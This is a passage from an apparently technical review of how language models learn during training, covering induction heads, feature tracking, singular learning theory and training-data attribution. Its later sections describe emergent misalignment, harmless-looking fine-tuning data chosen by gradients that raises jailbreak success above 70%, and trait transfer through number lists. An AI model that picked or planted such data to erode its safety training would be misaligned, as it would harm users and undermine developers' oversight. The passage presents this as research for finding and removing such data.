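A researcher who knew the ten skills could plot each one separately. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find such skills without knowing them in advance. They follow the loss on each example separately and group the examples whose losses fall at the same time. But one example may need several skills, so they also divide each change in its loss among different directions in the space of weights. For an example x and a direction b, the share of the change is approximately

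(b · ∇L_x) × (b · (w_new − w_old))

This is the slope of the loss along b multiplied by the distance the weights moved along b. The full method adds a correction for curvature.

The researchers tested the method on a network with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, such as the hundreds from the tens. It did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 from one column to the next, since at most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. When they grouped the curves for separate directions instead, 97% of the examples in the best group involved a carry.

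In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled the groups partly by hand, so the English result is less certain than the arithmetic one. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they have used it only on small models.

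Some sudden gains come from how a test is scored. If an answer counts as correct only when all five of its tokens are right, improving accuracy per token from 70% to 95% raises the score from 17% to 77%. Kangaslahti and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the loss, which gives partial credit.

The loss can also hide differences between finished models. In the experiment where some models trained on formal logic before ordinary text, the final losses Cheng and colleagues reported for the logic model and the model without initial training differ by only about 0.01, although the two models scored ten points apart on language tasks.

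### The order of skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They wrote 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The models learned to copy words early, followed by changing case, changing word forms (such as "run" to "running"), and translating. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late or not at all. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders (1 means identical) averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, even for models trained on different data.

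The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They argue, reasonably, that a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold also favours agreement, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

The researchers also expected a model to learn the parts of a task before the whole. For example, it should learn to turn "run" into "running" and to write words in capitals before it can turn "run" into "RUNNING". This was usually true, holding in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the model learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three it learned the combined task before both.

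Language models seem to learn grammar before meaning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the Pythia models' preference for correct word forms levelled off after 1 to 10 billion tokens, but their internal representations of words did not settle until after 100 billion. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first result comes from a test of behaviour and the second from a measure of how closely a word's representation matches its final state. A representation can keep shifting after the model has learned what the word means.

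### Honesty, deference and goals

Neither the 91 tasks nor the n-gram studies measure whether a model is honest, defers to its user or pursues a goal. Word prediction is easy to score at any checkpoint because ordinary text provides a correct next word at every position. Honesty is harder to score early in training because a model that gives a false answer may not yet have learned the true one. A rising honesty score could therefore reflect only growing knowledge.

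Traits also probably develop less regularly than word prediction does. Michaelov and colleagues included the extra Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues had trained with new seeds, and these runs went through the three phases almost identically. But their gender bias scores varied widely. Poor tests may explain most of that variation, though a real difference is plausible. A model's opinions about people affect only a small fraction of the words it has to predict, so two models can make very similar predictions on ordinary text and still treat a user differently.

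## Following changes inside the network

Some researchers also look inside the network at successive checkpoints to find changes that its predictions do not reveal. They may track a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one task) or the features that make up the model's internal activity, or measure how tightly the training data constrain the weights. Internal changes often happen at about the same time as changes in behaviour, but only some studies have tested whether one causes the other.

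### How induction heads copy a pattern

The best-known circuit copies a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Marta Oduya" and has just reached "Marta" again, and that each name is a single token. A model that relied on common word pairs would have no reason to expect "Oduya". The circuit produces it in two steps:

1. In an early layer, an attention head links each token to the one before it and copies information forward. The position of "Oduya" then carries a record that the previous token was "Marta".
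2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to positions that carry this record. It picks out "Oduya" and raises the probability that "Oduya" comes next.

This works even for a name that never appeared in training. It is a simple form of in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve predictions without changing the weights. The second step depends on the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do both.

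Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), they examined 34 models, and every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

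The two changes could have had a common cause, so the team also interfered with the circuit's formation. They altered the architecture to give each attention head direct information about the previous token, which let a single layer carry out both steps. Barez and colleagues recount that one-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never acquire, and that deeper models went through the sudden change earlier than they did without the alteration. The result is clearest for one-layer models, but the experiment is better evidence about development than switching off an induction head in a finished model, which shows only whether the model uses the head now.

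### How later work qualified the link

Later researchers found that the change is less sudden than it first appeared, and its link with in-context learning less direct. Singh and colleagues (2024) found in controlled settings that many heads each develop induction-like behaviour gradually, but their combined effect on the model's performance rises sharply.

Induction heads can also change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied prompts that contain a few worked examples of a task. In finished models, "function vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task, contribute most to performance on such prompts, and some of these heads began as induction heads. Someone who looked only at the finished model could therefore underestimate how much induction heads contributed to its development.

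Copying is only one kind of in-context learning, and researchers can separate it from other kinds by changing how they train the model. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model gets little reward for copying at any point in training.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of the model's size. It also found that whether they form at all depends strongly on how often word pairs repeat in the data and how reliably the second word follows the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the time until an induction head appears grows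 with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make the head take about four times as long to form.

### Delaying a grammatical structure

In the grammar experiment that Saphra described to Quanta, the internal structure was a pattern of attention that linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Chen and colleagues (2024), including Saphra, trained versions of BERT, which has about 110 million weights. Some of the models' attention heads began to make these links during a sharp drop in the loss.

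When the researchers suppressed this pattern during training, BERT acquired the grammatical ability later. The delay is good evidence that the pattern helps BERT learn grammar, but it does not prove that BERT's grammatical ability depends on this pattern alone. Suppressing the pattern may also have slowed other kinds of learning.

### Gradual changes behind a sudden jump

A behaviour can change abruptly after its mechanism has been growing for a long time. In grokking, a small network fits its training examples early but performs near chance on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them jumps. The standard example is modular arithmetic, which works like a clock, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock.

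Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm used by a trained network of this kind, then measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. The algorithm had developed steadily while accuracy on new examples stayed flat. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained the jump as a competition between a circuit that memorises answers and a more efficient one that generalises. They predicted from this that a trained network could also go back to memorising, and experiments confirmed it.

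These results come from tiny networks that see the same data many times, and Barez and colleagues caution that the numbers may not apply to large-scale pretraining. The measurement also required the finished algorithm, so researchers could not have used it as a warning during the first run.

Outputs can lag behind internal changes for a simpler reason. The last step in a language model is its readout, a table with one row of weights per token. The score for token v is

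score_v = h · w_v

where h is the model's internal state and w_v is the token's row. Training changes both, so a model may already hold the information it needs before its readout can express it.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested this with sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model must choose between "is" and "are". By step 512 of training, a simple classifier applied to the internal state of a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model could identify the subject as singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice between the two verbs was still at chance.

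The researchers then trained models with 31 million weights, varying only how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the outputs caught up with the internal state sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. This is causal evidence that the readout affects when an ability becomes visible, though each setting was run only once. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, close to when induction heads appear in large models. Part of a sudden improvement in that period may therefore come from the readout.

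### Matching features between checkpoints

A circuit study usually starts with a known task, but researchers can also look for internal changes without choosing a task in advance. They train sparse autoencoders to describe a model's activity as a combination of features. If x is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one position in the text, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ a_i d_i

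where b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is the feature's strength. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the approximation. Only a few strengths may differ from zero at once, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific.

An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint does not work well on another, because the model's internal directions change. Training a new one solves that problem but creates another, since feature 812 in the first autoencoder has no connection with feature 812 in the second. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, handled this as follows:

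1. They took seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, and trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at each checkpoint. Each allowed 32 active features at a time.
2. They recorded how strongly every feature responded at 20,000 positions in a sample of text.
3. They paired features from successive checkpoints so that the total correlation between their responses was as high as possible, and rejected any pair with a correlation below 0.5.

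This showed when each feature appeared and, in some cases, when it disappeared. About 50 features in each model stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through the run, 73% of these features were already present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one.

To test whether the persistent features mattered, the researchers removed them all at once from the finished model and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with removing two other groups of about the same size, one of broad features that had not persisted and one of features that responded about as often as the persistent ones but had no narrower features nested within them.

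| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160 million weights | Rise in loss, 410 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Without nested features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The persistent features mattered most in both models, but their difference from the broad ones is clear only in the larger model, because the 95% intervals overlap in the smaller one. The order of the other two groups is also reversed between the models. In the smaller model, nearly all the effect came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of text in other scripts. Removing the other 32, which include features for grammar and the structure of an argument, had almost no effect.

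Stecher and colleagues see the early features as a scaffold around which the rest of the model develops. But their definition of persistence favours early features, because a feature that first appeared at step 80,000 could be present in at most three of the six later checkpoints. They also used a classifier to predict from step 1,000 which features would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, it ranked the persistent one higher about four times in five. But of the 37 features it rated most likely to persist in the smaller model, only four did, because persistent features are so rare.

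The researchers call their evidence correlational. Removing a feature from a finished model shows that the model depends on it, but not that its early appearance shaped what came later. To test that, someone would have to prevent or delay the feature's development, as Chen and colleagues did with the grammatical structure.

### How the choice of checkpoints can create a finding

Researchers can fit one dictionary of features to all the checkpoints together, so they don't have to match features between checkpoints. Each feature then keeps its identity throughout training while its direction and strength change. He and colleagues did this for the readout weights of several models. They called a feature "early-decaying" if it was strong near the start of training and much weaker later.

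In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, 24.1% of the features were early-decaying. The team then fitted a second dictionary to the same model, again with 32 checkpoints, but starting at step 256 instead of step 0. The share fell to 0.02%.

The team ruled out the possibility that the features had simply decayed before step 256. When they followed the first dictionary's features only from that step onwards, 25.4% still counted as early-decaying. The second dictionary had learned a different set of features because it was trained without the earliest weights.

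The choice of earliest checkpoint matters when comparing models. The earliest checkpoint used for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 comes from step 150, and that model's dictionary contained almost no early-decaying features. Without the second Pythia dictionary, a researcher could easily have concluded that the two models develop differently. The share of early-decaying features also depends on the dictionary's size and how many features it can use at once, ranging from about 7% to 46% in the 160-million-weight Pythia.

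The timing of the change was much more stable. In 20 of the 21 dictionaries the team fitted to Pythia models, the main reorganisation of the readout fell between steps 512 and about 1,600.

He and colleagues also tested what some of the features do. They took internal states from step 1,000 of the 1-billion-weight model and decoded them with the dictionary's version of the final readout. Removing eight features lowered accuracy in choosing between singular and plural verbs from 90.0% to 48.7%, whereas removing comparable random features left it at 93.1%. The eight features therefore cause the readout's choice at that step, but the test doesn't show whether their formation caused the model to learn agreement.

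### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability uses mathematics to look for stages in training without first specifying a circuit or feature to track. It relies on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same outputs.

The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a trained setting of the weights, w*, and consider the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region, and in simple cases

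volume ∝ ε^λ

A small λ means the region shrinks slowly, so the model's parameters can change in many directions without making it much worse. Researchers therefore treat λ as a measure of the solution's complexity.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input by u + v. If the correct multiplier is 0 and every input is 1, the loss is (u + v)². The loss is zero wherever v = −u, so the low-loss region is a strip along that line. Its width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. If the loss were u² + v² instead, the region would be a disc with area πε, and λ would be 1. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100-fold but the strip's only 10-fold. Both cases have two weights, but λ is smaller in the first because the data constrain only the sum of the weights.

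Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network. Researchers instead use the estimator

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss over them. E is an average over settings w drawn at random near w*, and β controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. log is the natural logarithm.

With n = 10,000 in the example, log n is 9.21, β is 0.1086 and nβ is about 1,086. The probability of drawing a setting is proportional to e^(−nβ(u + v)²), so u + v follows a bell curve around 0. The average of (u + v)² is 1/(2nβ), or 0.00046. Since L(w*) is 0, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.00046, or 0.5, as expected.

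### Why a simple solution can come first

The theory also explains why learning might proceed in stages. It concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these as examples arrive. For large n, Bayesian learning prefers the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.1 higher than a complex one, but a λ lower by 5. After 100 examples, the simple solution's error penalty is 10 higher and its complexity penalty is 23 lower, so it is preferred. After 1,000 examples, its error penalty is 100 higher and its complexity penalty is only about 35 lower, so the complex solution is preferred. The preference switches at around 280 examples, and the switch can be abrupt.

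This suggests a way to determine which of several rules is easiest for a network to learn, a problem raised by the coin agent. According to the theory, if two rules earn the same reward, learning should favour the one with the smaller λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to determine which of several equally accurate algorithms Bayesian learning would favour. To estimate a rule's λ, a researcher still needs a network that already follows that rule, so the method does not yet provide a forecast before training.

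Real training uses gradient descent, which follows a single setting of the weights rather than working with probabilities over all possible settings. How closely it resembles Bayesian learning is still an open question. For now, researchers use the theory to suggest what they might see, then check by experiment.

### Stages in language models and game-playing agents

The main result so far for language models, described by Barez and colleagues, is that in small transformers the estimated coefficient changes at about the same times as recognisable stages of learning, including the formation of induction heads. Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with similar roles had similar curves over training, and the method revealed a previously undescribed circuit for common token sequences.

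A related quantity, the susceptibility, measures how a part of the network responds to a small change in the data. For example, it can measure how adding a little more computer code would affect the loss associated with a particular attention head, averaged over nearby settings of the weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* estimates susceptibilities for individual tokens from 400 random draws. A related method tracks how the influence of a training example changes between stages.

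Susceptibilities could help researchers choose data that produces a desired structure, which is the aim of *Patterning*. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* cites an experiment on a model with 3 million weights, in which researchers made induction heads form earlier, later or not at all by changing how much selected tokens counted in training. This is causal evidence that data affects internal structure, though only in a very small model.

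In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

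The agent learned in three stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region and collected the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change of stage, the regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. But during the last stage the coefficient gradually fell although the agent's behaviour barely changed.

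### Testing the coefficient against a known circuit

Other researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight model that scores outputs for reinforcement learning. At this size, they had no independently established circuit to check their measurements against. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides such a circuit for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model.

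The researchers identified 26 components that help the model close brackets correctly, and confirmed each component's role by interfering with it. For example, removing the information about which brackets were still open lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. At all 154 checkpoints, they then compared how much removing each of the model's 144 components changed the predictions with how sharply the predictions changed in response to small changes in that component's weights. The second measurement is related to the local learning coefficient but simpler.

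A component's sensitivity and the effect of removing it tended to change at the same time, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this came from a trend shared by the whole network. When Ji and colleagues compared a component's sensitivity with the typical removal effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. Sensitivity is therefore a better guide to when the network is changing than to which component is responsible.

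At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimates of the coefficient itself gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit.

They also found a problem with the usual way of drawing nearby weights, which is to run gradient descent with added noise. Under standard settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. An estimate from such draws may describe networks quite unlike the trained one. Keeping the draws closer to the trained weights did not help, because the estimate then depended almost entirely on the method's built-in assumptions. Ji and colleagues avoided this by using only draws that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

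None of this shows that changes in the coefficient cause changes in behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. Nearly all of those events concern copying, grammar or simple games, although some researchers have looked for a sudden transition in emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow flawed task.

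## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

Data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a trained model's behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would have been different without them. It doesn't require researchers to know in advance which data to test, whereas those who made induction heads form earlier or later by changing how much certain tokens counted already knew which tokens to try. A developer who could trace flattery this way would know which examples to remove before the next training run.

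The direct way to test how a training example affected a behaviour is to retrain the model without that example and compare the results. Testing every example this way would take about 2.27 million retrainings for the supervised fine-tuning of the small Olmo 3 Think alone, so researchers look for ways to predict the result.

### Two questions about one example

Suppose a model flatters its users, and a developer suspects a particular forum post in the training data. "Would the model flatter less without this post?" can mean two things:

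- If someone reshuffled the data and trained a new model without the post, how much less would it flatter, on average over many such runs?
- If someone repeated this exact run, with the same starting weights and data order but without the post, how much less would this model flatter?

Biderman and colleagues say researchers often confuse how much a training example affected a particular model with how much it matters on average. These can differ because data seen late in training has more influence. A post that happened to come near the end may matter a lot to this model but very little on average.

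Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show that a prediction about a newly trained model has an expected squared error of

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A better attribution method can shrink only the first term. Fixing the seed and data order makes the second term zero, so a perfect answer is possible for a single run. A developer planning the next run needs the average answer across seeds, while someone investigating what a deployed model did needs the answer for that model. An accurate single-run method can provide both, because researchers can average its answers over several seeds.

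An average can also miss an important effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to fit a curve and found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A training example could likewise leave the average flattery rate unchanged while causing some runs to produce models that flatter constantly and others to produce models that never do. Common methods are unreliable even for averages. According to *f-INE* (2025), the scores from three of them vary considerably when the data order changes.

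### Deriving the influence function

The best-known of these methods is the influence function, which statisticians developed long before deep learning. It predicts how a behaviour would respond to a tiny change in how much one example counts. Let L(w) be the loss summed over all examples, ℓ_k(w) the loss on example k, and φ(w) a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer. For a model with a single weight w, the derivation goes as follows:

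1. Count example k with weight 1 + ε, so that training minimises L(w) + εℓ_k(w). Setting ε to −1 removes the example.
2. At the minimum the slope is zero, so L′(w) + εℓ_k′(w) = 0.
3. When ε changes, w has to move to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives L″(w*) · dw/dε + ℓ_k′(w*) = 0, where w* is the original trained weight. Therefore dw/dε = −ℓ_k′(w*) / L″(w*).
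4. Multiply by φ′(w*), the rate at which the behaviour changes with the weight.

The result is

influence = −φ′(w*) × [1 / L″(w*)] × ℓ_k′(w*)

With many weights, the slopes become gradients and the second derivative becomes H, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction:

influence = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(w*)

An example therefore has a large influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour, and if the loss curves only gently in that direction. When the curve is gentle, moving the weights that way adds little to the loss on the other examples.

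Suppose a model predicts the same number w for everything and is trained on the examples 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(w − x)². The best w is the mean, 5. Each example adds 1 to the curvature, so L″ is 3. For the example 9, the slope ℓ′ is 5 − 9 = −4. If the behaviour is the prediction w, then φ′ is 1 and the influence is −1 × 1/3 × (−4), or 1.33. Removing the 9 should lower the prediction by 1.33, to 3.67.

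Retraining on 2 and 4 actually gives 3. The estimate is poor because removing a third of the data is too large a change for the formula. With 100 examples that average 5, the formula estimates that removing a 9 lowers the prediction by 0.04, and the true figure is 0.0404.

### Where large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Large networks have many equally good settings of the weights, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches any minimum.

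The matrix H may also have no inverse. In the earlier two-weight model with loss (u + v)², moving along the line v = −u leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula would have to divide by zero. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the result no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out. For a model with 7 billion weights, H also has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers can only approximate it.

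The formula also uses only the final weights, so it cannot separate the effect of pretraining data from that of fine-tuning data, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes.

Influence functions still work better than these problems suggest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a possible reason. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the formula approximates a more faithful calculation when training lasts long enough, even if the loss has many minima.

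A more faithful calculation follows the training run itself. Each update depends on the model's weights before it and on the examples in the batch, so one can apply the chain rule backwards through every update to find how the behaviour would change if a training example counted slightly more or less. Ilyas and Engstrom computed this exactly. To test their predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, retrained it with everything else fixed, and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

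This is strong evidence on the single-run question. But the predictions are straight-line extrapolations, so they may be less accurate for large or carefully chosen removals than for the removal of a random 1% of the data. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and answering each question takes about as much compute as another training run.

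Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce that computation by passing several questions back through the run at once, as a weighted mixture. They estimate the influence of every example on every question from a few well-chosen mixtures. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, their method beat others given the same number of passes. Doing the same for the whole pretraining of a frontier model would still take too much computation to be practical.

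### Checking influence against known causes

Even if a method finds influential examples, they may not contain what the researcher expected. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern, such as "the boy hurt himself", and another with every such sentence they could find removed. If only the first model learned the pattern, an approximate influence function applied to that model should identify those sentences as influential.

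For each test question, the best method picked the ten sentences it rated most influential. Up to 86% of these had the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for "himself" and similar words, where a simple keyword search scored 100%.

Many of the apparent mistakes were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because it also connects a pronoun to its subject. A keyword search would miss indirect examples like this, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate study in which removing influential ones reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences.

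Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, without also containing anything the test counted as a miss. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by the method that did best on grammar contained only one half. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The test was also less clear for facts, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by less than four percentage points. Models can often guess a fact from related ones, in which case no small set of sentences is responsible for it. The same may be true of traits such as flattery.

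### Why influence changes during training

A training example can help a network at one stage of training and hinder it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* with a small network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. Early on, training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn.

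Lee and colleagues measure influence in a way that works at any checkpoint and doesn't require inverting H. They draw many settings of the weights near the checkpoint and calculate

influence of example i on example j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

If settings that give a low loss on the dog also tend to give a low loss on the sparrow, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so putting more weight on the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow.

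The theory behind this measure, singular learning theory, also predicts that influence can peak at a phase transition. Suppose a fraction p of the probability is on the old solution and 1 − p on the new one, and that switching to the new solution changes the two losses by a and b. The switch then contributes

p(1 − p) × a × b

to the covariance. If the losses fall by 2 and 1, this is 0.5 when the two solutions are equally likely, but only 0.18 when one of them has 90% of the probability. A peak therefore helps to identify the examples that most distinguish the new stage from the old one.

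Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. In another test, the researchers removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data. This had the largest effect when the measured influence was greatest.

They also tried a timed intervention on a language model with 3 million parameters. For just 500 steps, they made tokens that continue a repeated pattern count four times as much. In the ordinary run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Adding the extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000, but adding it near the start delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. All the runs had the same starting parameters and data order, so timing caused the differences, though the best window might be different with another seed.

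Methods that add up an example's effects over a whole run can hide these changes. The dog example's early help and later harm could cancel out, leaving a total near zero even though the example mattered at both stages.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse, starting with the internal structure they want and working out which data would produce it. *Patterning* does this with susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. Let μ be a list of measurements of the network's structure and h a list of how much each kind of data counts. For small changes,

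dμ = χ dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To obtain a desired change in structure, one solves for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ_desired

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect, or comes as close as possible.

The method first identified tokens that a small language model's induction heads depend on. When training gave those tokens no weight, induction heads almost never formed. When it gave them four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two.

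A harder test used the bracket task, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit every training example. The researchers measured which training strings raised each rule's local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, and added more strings of those types. One type was correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Both rules reject these strings, so the new data still did not directly favour either rule.

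Researchers trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings where the rules disagree. A network scores 1 if it follows the nesting rule and 0 if it follows the counting rule. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.31. Adding the almost-nested strings lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned the counting rule. Adding another type of string, meant to favour the nesting rule, raised the average to 0.50.

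This gives considerable control over a difference that does not show up in the training score. It also partly answers the problem of the coin agent, because it changes which rule is easier to learn without adding an example that separates the rules. But the strings that favoured nesting were supposed to make counting more complex, and instead they made both rules simpler, especially nesting. The theory predicted the direction of the change but got the reason wrong, perhaps because the change to the data was large and the equation holds only for small ones. The method also needed networks that already followed each rule, which nobody has for a rule such as "tell the truth".

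### Memorisation and the order of the data

Attribution is easiest when a model repeats a text word for word, because researchers can match the text to its source. This is one reason research on memorisation is further along than research on traits.

The best example of a prediction made in advance is the Pythia researchers' hypothesis that models memorise data more when they see it later in training. The researchers' own first experiments found no effect of order, but Lesci and colleagues (2024) and Kuditipudi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the hypothesis with better methods. The Hubble experiments, which inserted passages during chosen parts of training, also support it.

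Biderman and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which a model needed to see a text several times before it could reproduce it exactly. When a model seems to have memorised a text after a single reading, the text often follows a template or common pattern that the model can reconstruct. More than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorised tokens used only components that serve ordinary language modelling. This helps explain why attempts to make a model forget a text often damage its other abilities.

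Order and repetition do not fully explain what a model memorises. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models take in new text most readily when they are 10 to 20% of the way through training, and other evidence that later checkpoints memorise more readily. These findings are hard to reconcile. One suggestion is that an early model has spare capacity but has not yet learned enough about language to store a passage exactly, while a later one has learned more but has less spare capacity. How much of a passage the finished model retains would then also depend on the training that followed. No theory yet combines these factors.

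### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Traits are harder to trace because the training examples that cause them may look nothing like the resulting behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, selected by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

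Reddy and colleagues wanted to find such examples in a dataset of nearly a million. They compute the gradient that each example would produce, compress it, and compare it with the gradients of unsafe responses. An example scores highly if training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on the unsafe responses. To save computation, they use only the last four blocks of the network and leave out the curvature matrix. Leaving out the matrix makes the method less effective, since the version without curvature was consistently the weakest in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, but a rough ranking may be enough to decide which examples to remove.

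They first tested the method on emergent misalignment, where a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers about other subjects. They collected harmful answers from two models, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers. Given one insecure and one secure example, the method ranked the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. At 60%, a developer who removed the top-scoring examples would also remove a lot of secure code. The scores also did not always carry over from one model's answers to another's.

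Retraining provides better evidence. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%, more than filtering with a language model as judge did, and largely preserved the models' abilities. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools. The result is evidence that the removed data as a whole weakened safety. Nobody has tested removing each kind of example separately, so it is not established that the failed tool use contributed.

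### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a person reading the data would find nothing to remove. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

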